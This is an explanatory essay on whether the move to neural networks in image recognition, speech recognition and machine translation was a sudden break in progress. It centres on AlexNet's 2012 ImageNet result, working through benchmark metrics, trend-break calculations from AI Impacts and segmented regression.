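# Sudden jumps and gradual improvement when AI fields switched to learned methods

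## What were the famous jumps, and how were they scored?

Researchers in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation used to design most of the working parts of their systems by hand and use data to adjust them. Between about 2010 and 2016, they switched to systems whose central part was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training runs examples through the network and slightly adjusts the weights, over and over, so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. Each field switched within a few years, and people tend to date each switch from one startling test result.

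In vision, the jump came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, entered the ImageNet contest in naming the objects in photographs. Its error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival team, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In speech, it came in 2011, when *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011), by three Microsoft researchers, reported that a deep network (one with many layers) had cut the error on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone calls, from 27.4% to 18.5%. In translation, it came at the 2016 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reported that the team's neural systems were best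 or joint best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered, among systems that used only the organisers' training data.

### Engineered and learned methods

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write in a review for *Nature* that for decades, anyone who built a pattern-recognition system first had to design a feature extractor, a procedure that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers that a fairly simple classifier can use. Designing a good one took skill and knowledge of the subject. An engineered method is a system like this, in which people largely designed the features, rules or components, even if it fits some of its numbers to data. A learned method finds its internal features in the data. The three reviewers had spent much of their careers arguing for learned methods, but their description of the older practice matches the contest records.

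In vision, the team from the company NEC that won the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, described each photograph with SIFT and LBP, two hand-written methods for summarising the edges and textures in small patches of an image. Further hand-chosen steps recoded those summaries, and a standard classifier then learned from labelled photographs which summaries went with which objects. In 2012, the Toronto team instead fed the red, green and blue values of the pixels into a network and trained its 60 million parameters. LeCun and colleagues explain that the first layer of such a network typically learns to respond to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of familiar objects, without anyone writing these detectors by hand.

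The standard speech recognizer before 2011 was the GMM-HMM, which *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes. A hand-designed formula converted each short slice of sound into a set of coefficients, discarding whatever its designers thought irrelevant to telling words apart. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented speech as a chain of states, each a fragment of a speech sound, which let the recognizer handle faster and slower speech. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves, scored how well each slice fitted each state. Microsoft's 2011 system was a hybrid that replaced only the GMM with a deep network, which took several neighbouring slices as input and gave a probability for every state. The hybrid kept the HMM and, in the usual setup, the coefficients. The network's training targets also came from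 an alignment of sound to states that a GMM-HMM had produced.

The switch to learned methods was more complete in translation. A phrase-based system counts which short phrases correspond in a large body of translated text, then assembles new sentences from the stored pairs. A separate model, also built from counts, scores how much the output resembles normal text in the target language. The numbers all come from data, but people decided what to count and how to combine the counts. The counts also treat each word as a separate item, so examples containing "Tuesday" don't help the system translate "Wednesday". Neural translation uses a single network, trained to turn source sentences into target sentences. One half, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, produces the translation from them word by word. The Edinburgh systems of 2016 worked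 this way and used a mechanism called attention, which lets the decoder weigh different source words at each step.

### Tests, baselines and best prior systems

A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, which lets different groups compare results. Developers fit their systems on a training set, and the score comes from a test set of examples the system has not seen, so a system that only memorised its training examples would do badly. In 2012 ImageNet had about 1.4 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams submitted their guesses and learned their scores at the end. For WMT, the organisers take recent newspaper articles and pay professional translators to write the reference translations, which came to about 3,000 sentences for most language pairs in 2016.

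A baseline is the system that researchers choose to compare their new result with. It is easily confused with the best prior system, which is the one with the strongest earlier result on the same test, whatever data or techniques it used. Sennrich and colleagues, for instance, report gains of 4.3 to 11.2 points over baselines that were plainer versions of their own neural systems. Those gains measure the effect of extra training text and other refinements, not the margin of neural over phrase-based translation. In the Microsoft experiment, the baseline was a GMM-HMM that, like the new system, transcribed each call in a single pass and did not adjust for the individual speaker. This comparison is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the network, but it does not establish whether 27.4% was the best earlier result on those calls.

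Training data can also differ. AlexNet's 15.3% came from entries trained on additional ImageNet pictures, and the same team scored 16.4% using only the contest's own training set.

### Three ways of counting mistakes

ImageNet's measure is top-5 error. Each photograph has one official label but may show several things, and Russakovsky and colleagues give the case of a picture with the label "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A system that answers "apple" has not really gone wrong. The rules therefore allow five guesses per picture, and a mistake counts only if the official label is not among them. Suppose a system sees ten photographs and the official label turns up among its five guesses for eight of them. Its top-5 error is 2/10, or 20%, even if its first guess was right only five times. (Its top-1 error, which considers the first guess alone, would be 50%.)

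For comparison, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, reports a median human error of 19% from a small and casual sample of five people. In the organisers' own study, a person who had practised on several hundred images got down to about 5%.

Speech researchers use word error rate, or WER. They line up the transcript with what the speaker said and count the substitutions (S), the deletions (D) and the insertions (I), meaning wrong, missing and added words. They then divide by the number of words spoken (N):

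WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "she will meet the new doctor at noon on Friday" and the transcript reads "she will meet the new actor at noon Friday". The transcript has one substitution, "actor" for "doctor", and one omission, "on". That is two errors in ten spoken words, so the WER is 2/10, or 20%. Added words also count as errors, so a bad enough transcript can score above 100%.

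Translation is harder to mark, since a sentence has many good translations. Human judges can do it, but slowly and at some expense, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed a cheap automatic substitute in *BLEU* (2002). The score compares a system's output with a human reference translation and asks what share of the output's single words, two-word sequences, three-word sequences and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit no more often than the reference contains it. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares, and BP for a penalty on output that is too short,

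BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the reference is "the police will close the road on Monday" and the output is "the police will close the street on Monday", seven of the eight single words match, as do five of the seven pairs, three of the six triples and two of the five four-word sequences. The product of these four shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is about 0.59. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the BLEU score is 59 for a translation most readers would call perfect. If the output instead stops after "the police will close the", every sequence in it occurs in the reference, so all four shares are 1. But it has five words where the reference has eight, so the penalty is e^(1 − 8/5), or 0.55, and the score is 55. The useless fragment scores only slightly below the good translation. Single sentences often produce oddities like this, which is one reason for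 pooling the counts over a whole test set, as Papineni (2002) describes.

Pooling does not fix every problem with BLEU. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) based its official ranking on about 570,000 pairwise comparisons by human judges. Its plots of those judgments against BLEU show that systems using hand-written rules did much better with the judges than on BLEU. The judges ranked one of these rule-based systems first for English to Russian. Bojar and colleagues concluded that automatic scores are not enough to compare different kinds of systems fairly, and this applies to comparisons of phrase-based and neural translation.

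A ten-point improvement therefore represents quite different amounts of progress in top-5 error, WER and BLEU. For the two error rates, people often use the relative error reduction, which is the fall in error divided by the earlier error. The Microsoft result is a fall of 8.9 points from 27.4, or about a third. AlexNet's is a fall of 10.9 points from 26.2, or 42%, which LeCun and colleagues somewhat overstate as "almost halving". BLEU is not an error rate, and people usually quote the difference in points.

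### Better, suddenly better, and unforeseen

Writers soon described these jumps in dramatic terms. In *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Chang (2011), a Microsoft writer, called the Switchboard figure "astonishing". In the abstract of *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013), who had led the experiment, called the improvement from deep networks, by then over 40%, "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* gives the starkest version of the vision story. "After years of nothing", according to the post, object detection accuracy began to rise, and the one or two deep-learning entries of 2012 scored far above the apparent ceiling of the older techniques.

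Accounts like these usually claim that the new method was better, that it was suddenly better, and that nobody could have seen it coming. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that a method was better requires a fair comparison with the best prior system. Showing that it was suddenly better also requires enough earlier results to estimate what score the old trend would have produced that year. Showing that nobody could have seen it coming requires evidence of what people expected and what they had already observed elsewhere.

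The team behind the Switchboard experiment expected an improvement but underestimated its size. Deep networks had already cut errors by about 16% on a different task, voice search, and Seide told Chang that the team was hoping for 16% to 20% on Switchboard. The gain ended up above 30%. In vision, the "years of nothing" do not fit ImageNet itself, where the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011 with engineered methods. Two years of results are weak evidence of a trend, but they do show some progress. Quick adoption is also not proof of a sudden gain. The vast majority of ImageNet entries used deep networks by 2013, but they could have switched after a modest but convincing win.

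Whether the gain was sudden matters mainly because a sudden gain gives less warning. Suppose the best error on a benchmark goes 30%, 28%, 26% in successive years. If it falls to 16% the next year, that is a jump: the old trend would have taken four years longer to get there, and someone following the scores carefully had no reason to expect it. If the error instead goes 21%, 16%, 11%, that is a change of slope, a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. An observer might dismiss the 21% as a lucky year, but the 16% is the second result in a row to beat the old trend, so the observer can revise the forecast before the error reaches 11%. The second series also leaves time to react before the error reaches 16%, because it takes a year longer to get there. People preparing for what AI systems will be able to do would like to know which pattern is more common.

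Even a real jump on a benchmark need not surprise everyone, because there may be warnings besides the benchmark's own trend. In the *Nature* review, LeCun and colleagues wrote that mainstream researchers largely ignored convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belongs, until the 2012 contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, points out that such networks had won a public contest in recognising traffic signs in 2011, with a third of the errors of the nearest rival program. Schmidhuber's own laboratory built the winner, so he has a stake in who gets credit. But the contest took place a year before AlexNet's win, and anyone in the field could have looked up the result.

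## How can we tell whether a result broke the trend?

Calling AlexNet's 2012 score a jump implies a claim about what the field would have scored that year without it. AI Impacts developed a way to quantify such claims while searching the history of technology for sudden advances, from ship sizes to cotton gins. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, covers 38 trends, most of them chosen because somebody suspected a jump. The project measures jumps in years of prior progress, meaning how many more years the old trend would have needed to reach the same result. Jumps in error rates and in BLEU scores can therefore both be stated in years, even though the two measures have no common unit.

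### From scores to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher chooses a metric, such as top-5 error on ImageNet, and collects the best known result at each date. The researcher then decides what shape the earlier trend had. The default is a straight line (the same amount of progress each year) or an exponential (the same percentage each year), unless the data clearly follow some other curve. The rate of progress is the average between the first and last points of the earlier trend, with no line of best fit. Continuing at that rate gives a prediction for the date of the new result. The last step converts the surplus over the prediction into years:

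rate = (last earlier value − first earlier value) / (years between them)

years of prior progress = (new value − last earlier value) / rate − (years since the last earlier value)

With error rates, the gain and the rate are both negative, so the signs cancel.

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but five of those years were expected anyway, so the jump is 95 years. Without subtracting the expected progress, any metric with long gaps between records would seem to jump constantly. AI Impacts accepts that if a field stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day, the formula gives zero, although people at the time would probably call that a jump.

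AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher separately judges whether the result clearly departed from an established trend, and if it did, the jump is called "robust". If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, the trend could plausibly have continued in many ways, so a result that differs from the best guess isn't very surprising.

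### The calculation for AlexNet

The winning top-5 error at ImageNet was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, counting only systems trained on the contest's own images. Raw error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, cut it by another 9.4 points, equal to about 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so AlexNet was about 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

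The same calculation works on other scales. One takes the logarithm of the error, and another takes its reciprocal (one divided by the error).

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of error | −1.266 | −1.355 | −1.808 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
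| Reciprocal of error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

These match the 3, 4 and 6 years reported in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. (AI Impacts used base-2 logarithms, but the base cancels out.) AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial only if it reaches ten years, so AlexNet does not qualify.

That standard suits trends that run for centuries better than it suits a three-year-old contest. On raw error, AlexNet could not have met it, because even a system that made no mistakes would have gained only 25.8 points. That is 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 after subtracting the one year of progress already expected. AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7% to meet the standard on the logarithmic scale, and about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. The number of years is more informative here than the verdict of "not substantial".

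### Which scale is right?

The choice of scale barely changes the prediction for 2012. Continuing the old trend for one more year gives 23.4% on raw error, 23.6% on the logarithm and 23.8% on the reciprocal, so AlexNet's 16.4% beat the prediction by 7.0 to 7.4 points. The scale has more effect on when the old methods would have reached 16.4%, which is around 2015 on raw error, 2016 on the logarithm and 2018 on the reciprocal.

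Raw error is the hardest measure to defend over that distance. If it fell steadily by 2.4 points a year, it would reach zero in about 2022 and then become negative, which is impossible. AI Impacts also objects that cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Over a year or two, assuming a straight line introduces little inaccuracy.

On the logarithmic scale, steady progress means removing the same share of the remaining errors each year, here about 8.5%. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of pictures a system processes per mistake, and steady progress adds a third of a picture each year. That trend is very slow, because each halving of the error takes twice as long as the one before. AI Impacts considers both scales more plausible than raw error but doesn't choose between them.

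There is some later support for something close to the logarithm. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Scores change slowly when a test is far too hard or far too easy for the model, and quickly in between. Rearranging gives

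log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. If capability grows steadily, so do the log-odds, but raw error does not change steadily. For AlexNet, the log-odds scale gives 3.7 years. When errors are small, this scale is nearly the same as the logarithm of the error, so the two give similar answers. Ho and colleagues chose the curve partly for simplicity and fitted it to much more recent models, so it can't establish how image recognition would have progressed from 2011. Still, about four years seems the most reasonable estimate from these three scores, and an estimate of six assumes a rather pessimistic view of the older methods.

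The size of a jump can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. According to AI Impacts, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if earlier ship sizes were growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date.

### A trend drawn through two points

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, and ImageNet had exactly two before AlexNet. Two points are enough to calculate a rate of progress, but curves of many shapes can pass through them, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

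The old rate is also uncertain. If the best error in 2011 had been 27.5% instead of 25.8%, the old rate would be 0.7 points a year and AlexNet's gain would be 11.1 points. The answer on raw error would then be 11.1 / 0.7 − 1, or about 15 years, which would be a substantial jump. Using the logarithm of the error, it would be about 20 years, and using the reciprocal, about 26. If the 2011 error had instead been 24.1%, 1.7 points below the actual score, the raw-error answer would be less than one year. The 2011 score has this much influence because a worse score both increases AlexNet's gain and reduces the rate it is divided by.

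Luck in the choice of test pictures would not have made the 2011 score that different. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the 100,000 test pictures from 2012 and got a 99.9% confidence interval of 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's error rate of 26.2%. If the 2011 winner's error rate were half a point higher or lower, the answer based on raw error would be between 2.1 and 4.2 years.

The measured trend also depends on which teams happened to enter. The organisers list only four teams for 2011, and the second-best had an error of 31.0%. If the winner, Xerox's European research centre, had not entered, the best score would have been worse than the previous year's, and the formula would have had no progress to divide by. A confidence interval computed from test pictures does not account for this. A longer record helps somewhat, because one missing team would then change only one point among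 many.

### A jump or a change of slope

Because the formula tests one result at a time, it detects jumps well but changes of slope poorly. The table uses an invented benchmark on which the lowest error falls by two points a year for four years. It shows the old trend continuing from year 5, along with three other possible outcomes.

| Best error, % | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
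|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Jump only | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Change of slope only | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Jump and change of slope | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 24 | 19 | 14 | 9 |

In year 5, a fall to 24% puts a field (34 − 24) / 2 − 1 = 4 years ahead of the old trend, while a fall to 29% puts it only a year and a half ahead. But the field that fell to 29% has the steeper slope, and by year 7 it has the lower error. By year 8 it is six years ahead of the old trend, while the field that only jumped is still four years ahead. We also can't distinguish a jump alone from a jump with a change of slope in year 5, since the error is 24% in both cases.

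Statisticians who study the effect of a new policy or a sudden shock have a standard tool for this, called segmented regression. It fits one line before the event and another after it. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives it in this form:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε

Y is the score at time t, T is the time of the break, D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and ε is noise. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ is the jump (the gap between the new line and the old one at the break), and β₃ is the change in slope. With the break at year 4, the invented field that only jumped has β₂ = −8 and β₃ = 0. The field that only changed slope has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −3, and the one that did both has β₂ = −5 and β₃ = −3.

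Estimating all four numbers takes at least two points on each side of the break, because a single point has no slope. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) lists rules of thumb from earlier work that set the minimum higher, at six, eight or twelve. Its simulations, modelled on pupils' test results around the COVID school closures, showed that the chance of detecting a jump depended mostly on how many pupils took the tests, and the chance of detecting a change of slope on how many times they were tested. For benchmarks, this suggests that a bigger test set helps to establish a jump, although it doesn't remove the variation caused by which teams enter, and that only more rounds of results can establish a change of slope. When the 2012 ImageNet results came out, there were two points before the break and one after it, so nobody could have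 estimated a change of slope.

As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising result and starts a new, faster one after two in a row. Progress can speed up without a large jump. AI Impacts reports that land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164 at around the time of the first jet-propelled car, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones. The highest temperature at which a material can superconduct both jumped and began rising faster. A compound discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees.

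Segmented regression is easier when the date of the break is known in advance, as it is for a school closure. Anyone watching AI progress has to find the date in the same data they are testing for a break. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated benchmark results. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further. An analyst who picks out a break by eye probably does no better than this method.

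### Changing tests, ceilings and yearly contests

All of this assumes that scores from different years measure the same thing, which was not quite true of ImageNet. Between 2010 and 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", in which it was hard to mark where the object was. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. But the whole earlier trend is only 2.4 points, so a 2011 test that was one point easier would account for over 40% of it.

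The organisers later published the answers to the 2010 test, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper that introduced AlexNet, compares three methods on those pictures. The top-5 error was 28.2% for the best method of 2010, 25.7% for a later engineered method and 17.0% for AlexNet. If we count the later engineered method as the 2011 result, we can apply the formula again using results from a single test. The top-1 errors (first guess only) were 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%.

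| Scores used | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, top-5 | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 2010 test throughout, top-5 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 2010 test throughout, top-1 | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 years |

Holding the test fixed shortens the jump a little. Switching to top-1 error, with the same methods and pictures, lengthens it again, and nearly doubles it on raw error, because the engineered methods' first guesses had barely improved between the two dates and the old rate of progress was therefore low. AI Impacts' choice of top-5 error was natural, since it was the contest's official measure, but somebody who wanted a bigger or smaller number could have got one by measuring the jump differently.

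When scores are near the highest a test allows, a large advance can look small. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, so that even a perfect system scores an error of about 3%. A system that goes from 5% to 4% has removed half of the errors it could remove, but its relative error reduction is only 20%. This was not a problem for ImageNet in 2012. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3%, far below AlexNet's error. By contrast, scores on a test that is far too hard for every system stay flat for years while the systems improve, then climb quickly, which is one of several ways smooth progress can look sudden.

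Yearly contests don't show what happens between them. A field that began improving by about 0.8 points a month right after the 2011 contest would have produced the same 16.4% a year later as a field that stood still for eleven months and then found AlexNet. The first is a change of slope and the second is a jump, but three annual scores fit both equally well. Dating conventions can also make progress look more sudden. If AI Impacts knows only that an advance came at some point between 2010 and 2015, it records the advance in 2015, which assigns up to five years of progress to one date. In segmented regression, the same problem arises in choosing T, the time of the break. If the break is placed at year 5 of the invented series instead of year 4, the field that only changed slope appears to have jumped by three points as well. More frequent results on the same test, including scores that research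 groups record during development, would help distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

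## Was the 2012 ImageNet result a break from the trend?

AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend, but that trend is based on only two contests. The quality of the systems AlexNet beat and the winning scores of the next few years are better evidence of what changed in 2012.

### The pipeline AlexNet beat

The contest began in 2010 with 1,000 kinds of object, as a larger version of PASCAL VOC, an older yearly contest with 20. Only 21 teams entered in the first three years. The strongest soon settled on a design with three stages: local descriptors, an encoding called the Fisher vector, and a linear classifier. With this design, Xerox's research centre came second in 2010 and first in 2011, and a University of Tokyo team came second in 2012. *Deep Fisher Kernels* describes encodings of this kind, combined with linear classifiers, as a de facto standard.

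*Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical version. The system takes small overlapping patches, at seven sizes, every few pixels across the photograph. SIFT turns each patch into 128 numbers, which mostly describe the directions of its edges, and a standard compression step reduces these to 80.

A photograph yields thousands of patches, but the classifier needs one list of fixed length, and producing that list is the job of the Fisher vector. Beforehand, the system fits a mixture of 256 bell curves to patches from the training pictures, so that each curve stands for a common kind of patch. For a new photograph, it then computes two sets of numbers for each curve k:

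u_k = 1 / (N√w_k) × Σ q_ik (x_i − μ_k) / σ_k

v_k = 1 / (N√(2w_k)) × Σ q_ik [((x_i − μ_k) / σ_k)² − 1]

Here x_i is the description of patch i, N is the number of patches, and q_ik is the probability that patch i belongs to curve k. Curve k has centre μ_k, spread σ_k and weight w_k. The numbers in u measure how far the photograph's patches sit from the centre of the curve, and those in v measure whether the patches are more or less spread out than usual. Sánchez and Perronnin describe this as encoding patches by their deviation from a "universal" model. With 256 curves and 80 numbers per patch, the Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 entries. The system also encodes parts of the picture separately to keep some information about where things are, which brings the total to 327,680.

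In the last stage, a linear classifier for each category multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results. The categories with the highest totals become the guesses. Only this stage learns from the labels, so if SIFT discards a detail that would help tell two breeds of dog apart, more labelled training data can't recover it.

### How AlexNet worked

In AlexNet, the labels influence every stage. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each one responds at each position. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The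 last three layers are fully connected, and the final one gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise 1.2 million pictures, and the Toronto team used two main methods to prevent this. One was data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. The team cut random 224 by 224 pixel squares out of each 256 by 256 picture, mirrored half of them and varied the colours. The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. The team also used units that output max(0, x) instead of the usual S-shaped response. A small test network learned about six times faster with these units.

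The team trained the network on two graphics cards, which were designed for video games but can also do a neural network's arithmetic quickly. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the pictures. The split network had a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a single-card network with half as many filters per layer.

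### One network, five networks and seven

The paper reports several scores for 2012, because the team combined networks in different ways.

| System | Training pictures | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest only | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | Contest only | 16.4% |
| One network, first trained on all of ImageNet | About 15 million | 16.6% |
| Average of seven networks | Five on contest pictures only, two first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
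| Runner-up: average of several Fisher vector classifiers | Contest only | 26.2% |

People usually quote the 15.3% error rate because it was the team's best entry. The 16.4% entry is better for comparing methods because, like the runner-up, it averaged several models and used only the contest's pictures. With that entry, the relative error reduction is 37% instead of 42%, and with a single network it is still 31%. On the logarithmic scale, one network was 2.9 years ahead of the old trend, five were 4.1 years ahead, and seven were 4.9 years ahead.

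The 2012 contest result was not a fluke of one test, because a single network made about a third fewer errors than the best engineered system on three sets of pictures. On the 2010 test pictures, AlexNet had an error of 17.0%, which was 34% lower than the 25.7% of the best published engineered system, an average of two Fisher vector classifiers. The Toronto team ran most of its experiments on the 2010 data, which may have made its error there slightly too low, but the 2012 labels were secret and the margin was similar. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, the team's error was 40.9% and the best published error was 60.9%, a reduction of 33%, though the two groups divided the pictures into training and test sets differently.

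The engineered systems did not improve in 2012. The old trend predicted an error of about 23.6%, but the best engineered entry had 26.2%, slightly worse than Xerox's winning 25.8% in 2011. Xerox's error rose to 27.1%. The new dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder, and one year is too short to establish a plateau. But if the old methods had reached one, AlexNet was further ahead of them than the trend calculation suggests.

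Evidence also suggests that AlexNet's gain came from several smaller improvements. The team reports how much four of its refinements cut the top-5 error: 1.2 points for the larger network on two cards, 1.2 for a step that evens out the units' responses, 0.3 for a change in how the network summarises neighbouring responses, and 1.3 for averaging its guesses over ten crops of each test picture. Adding these back to the single network's 18.2% gives about 22%. This estimate is rough because the effects may overlap, but a network without the refinements would probably have been only a point or two ahead of the old trend. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on the conference's website gives an error of 18.9% on the 2010 pictures for a network with 500,000 units, while the paper itself gives 17.0% and 650,000 units. The abstract probably describes an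 earlier version of the network. Outsiders saw one large improvement because the team entered the contest after making most of the smaller ones.

### Were the Fisher vectors undertuned?

Small choices could make a big difference to the engineered systems too. In *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) modified the Fisher vector method and raised its average precision on the 2007 PASCAL VOC pictures from 47.9% to 58.3%. To measure average precision, the system ranks all the test pictures for each kind of object by its confidence that they contain that object. The score is high if the pictures that contain the object come first, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

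Chatfield and colleagues, from the Oxford group that had entered a Fisher vector system in 2012, suspected that some of the networks' advantage came from techniques that would help any method, mainly data augmentation, since researchers had mostly used it with networks. They therefore tuned both kinds of system and gave them the same augmentation and the same type of final classifier.

| System | Augmentation | Mean average precision, VOC 2007 |
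|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, earlier published version | No | 61.7% |
| Fisher vectors, tuned | No | 65.4% |
| Fisher vectors, tuned | Yes | 68.0% |
| Network similar to AlexNet | Yes | 77.4% |
| Newer network | No | 77.0% |
| Newer network | Yes | 79.9% |

The network similar to AlexNet was 15.7 points ahead of the earlier Fisher vectors. Tuning and augmenting the Fisher vectors cut that lead to 9.4 points, so the weak baseline accounts for about 40% of the original gap. Augmentation improved both kinds of system by about three points. The newer network was 11.6 points ahead of the tuned Fisher vectors when neither used augmentation and 11.9 points ahead when both did. Augmentation therefore makes the comparison unfair only if the network uses it and the Fisher vectors don't.

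Some of the remaining gap may come from extra training data, because the networks had first trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures, while the Fisher vector classifiers learned from about 5,000 labelled VOC pictures. In the ImageNet contest, both kinds of system could use the same training set, but Chatfield and colleagues give no ImageNet score for their tuned Fisher vectors. If tuning had closed 40% of the gap there as well, the runner-up's error in 2012 would have been about 22% instead of 26.2%, though this is a guess based on a different test, scored differently. AlexNet would still have been almost six points ahead, but the engineered systems would have been slightly better than their old trend and level with my rough figure for a plainer network.

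Researchers kept improving Fisher vectors after 2012, mostly by borrowing from neural networks. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman stacked Fisher encodings in layers. This beat the standard version, and they considered it competitive with convolutional networks. *Deep Fisher Kernels* used the labels to adjust the bell curves as well as the classifier, which also improved results. In *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, Perronnin and Larlus (2015) kept the Fisher vector as the first stage but replaced the linear classifier with several trained layers, and clearly outperformed standard Fisher vector systems. These results are evidence that the older pipeline had room to improve. But much of the improvement came from adding depth or learning more from the labels, so it is hard to credit to engineered methods.

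### The winning error after 2012

If 2012 had been a one-off jump, progress should have returned to roughly its old pace, a relative error reduction of about 9% a year.

| Year | Lowest error | Fall in points | Relative error reduction | Pictures per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
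| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 2.2 | 33% | 22.3 |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and are for the contest winners that used only the contest's training pictures. The 2015 figure comes from AI Impacts and is for a single 152-layer network on the validation pictures, a separate labelled set for checking progress. The best error that year was probably a little lower, because averaging several networks usually reduces the error.

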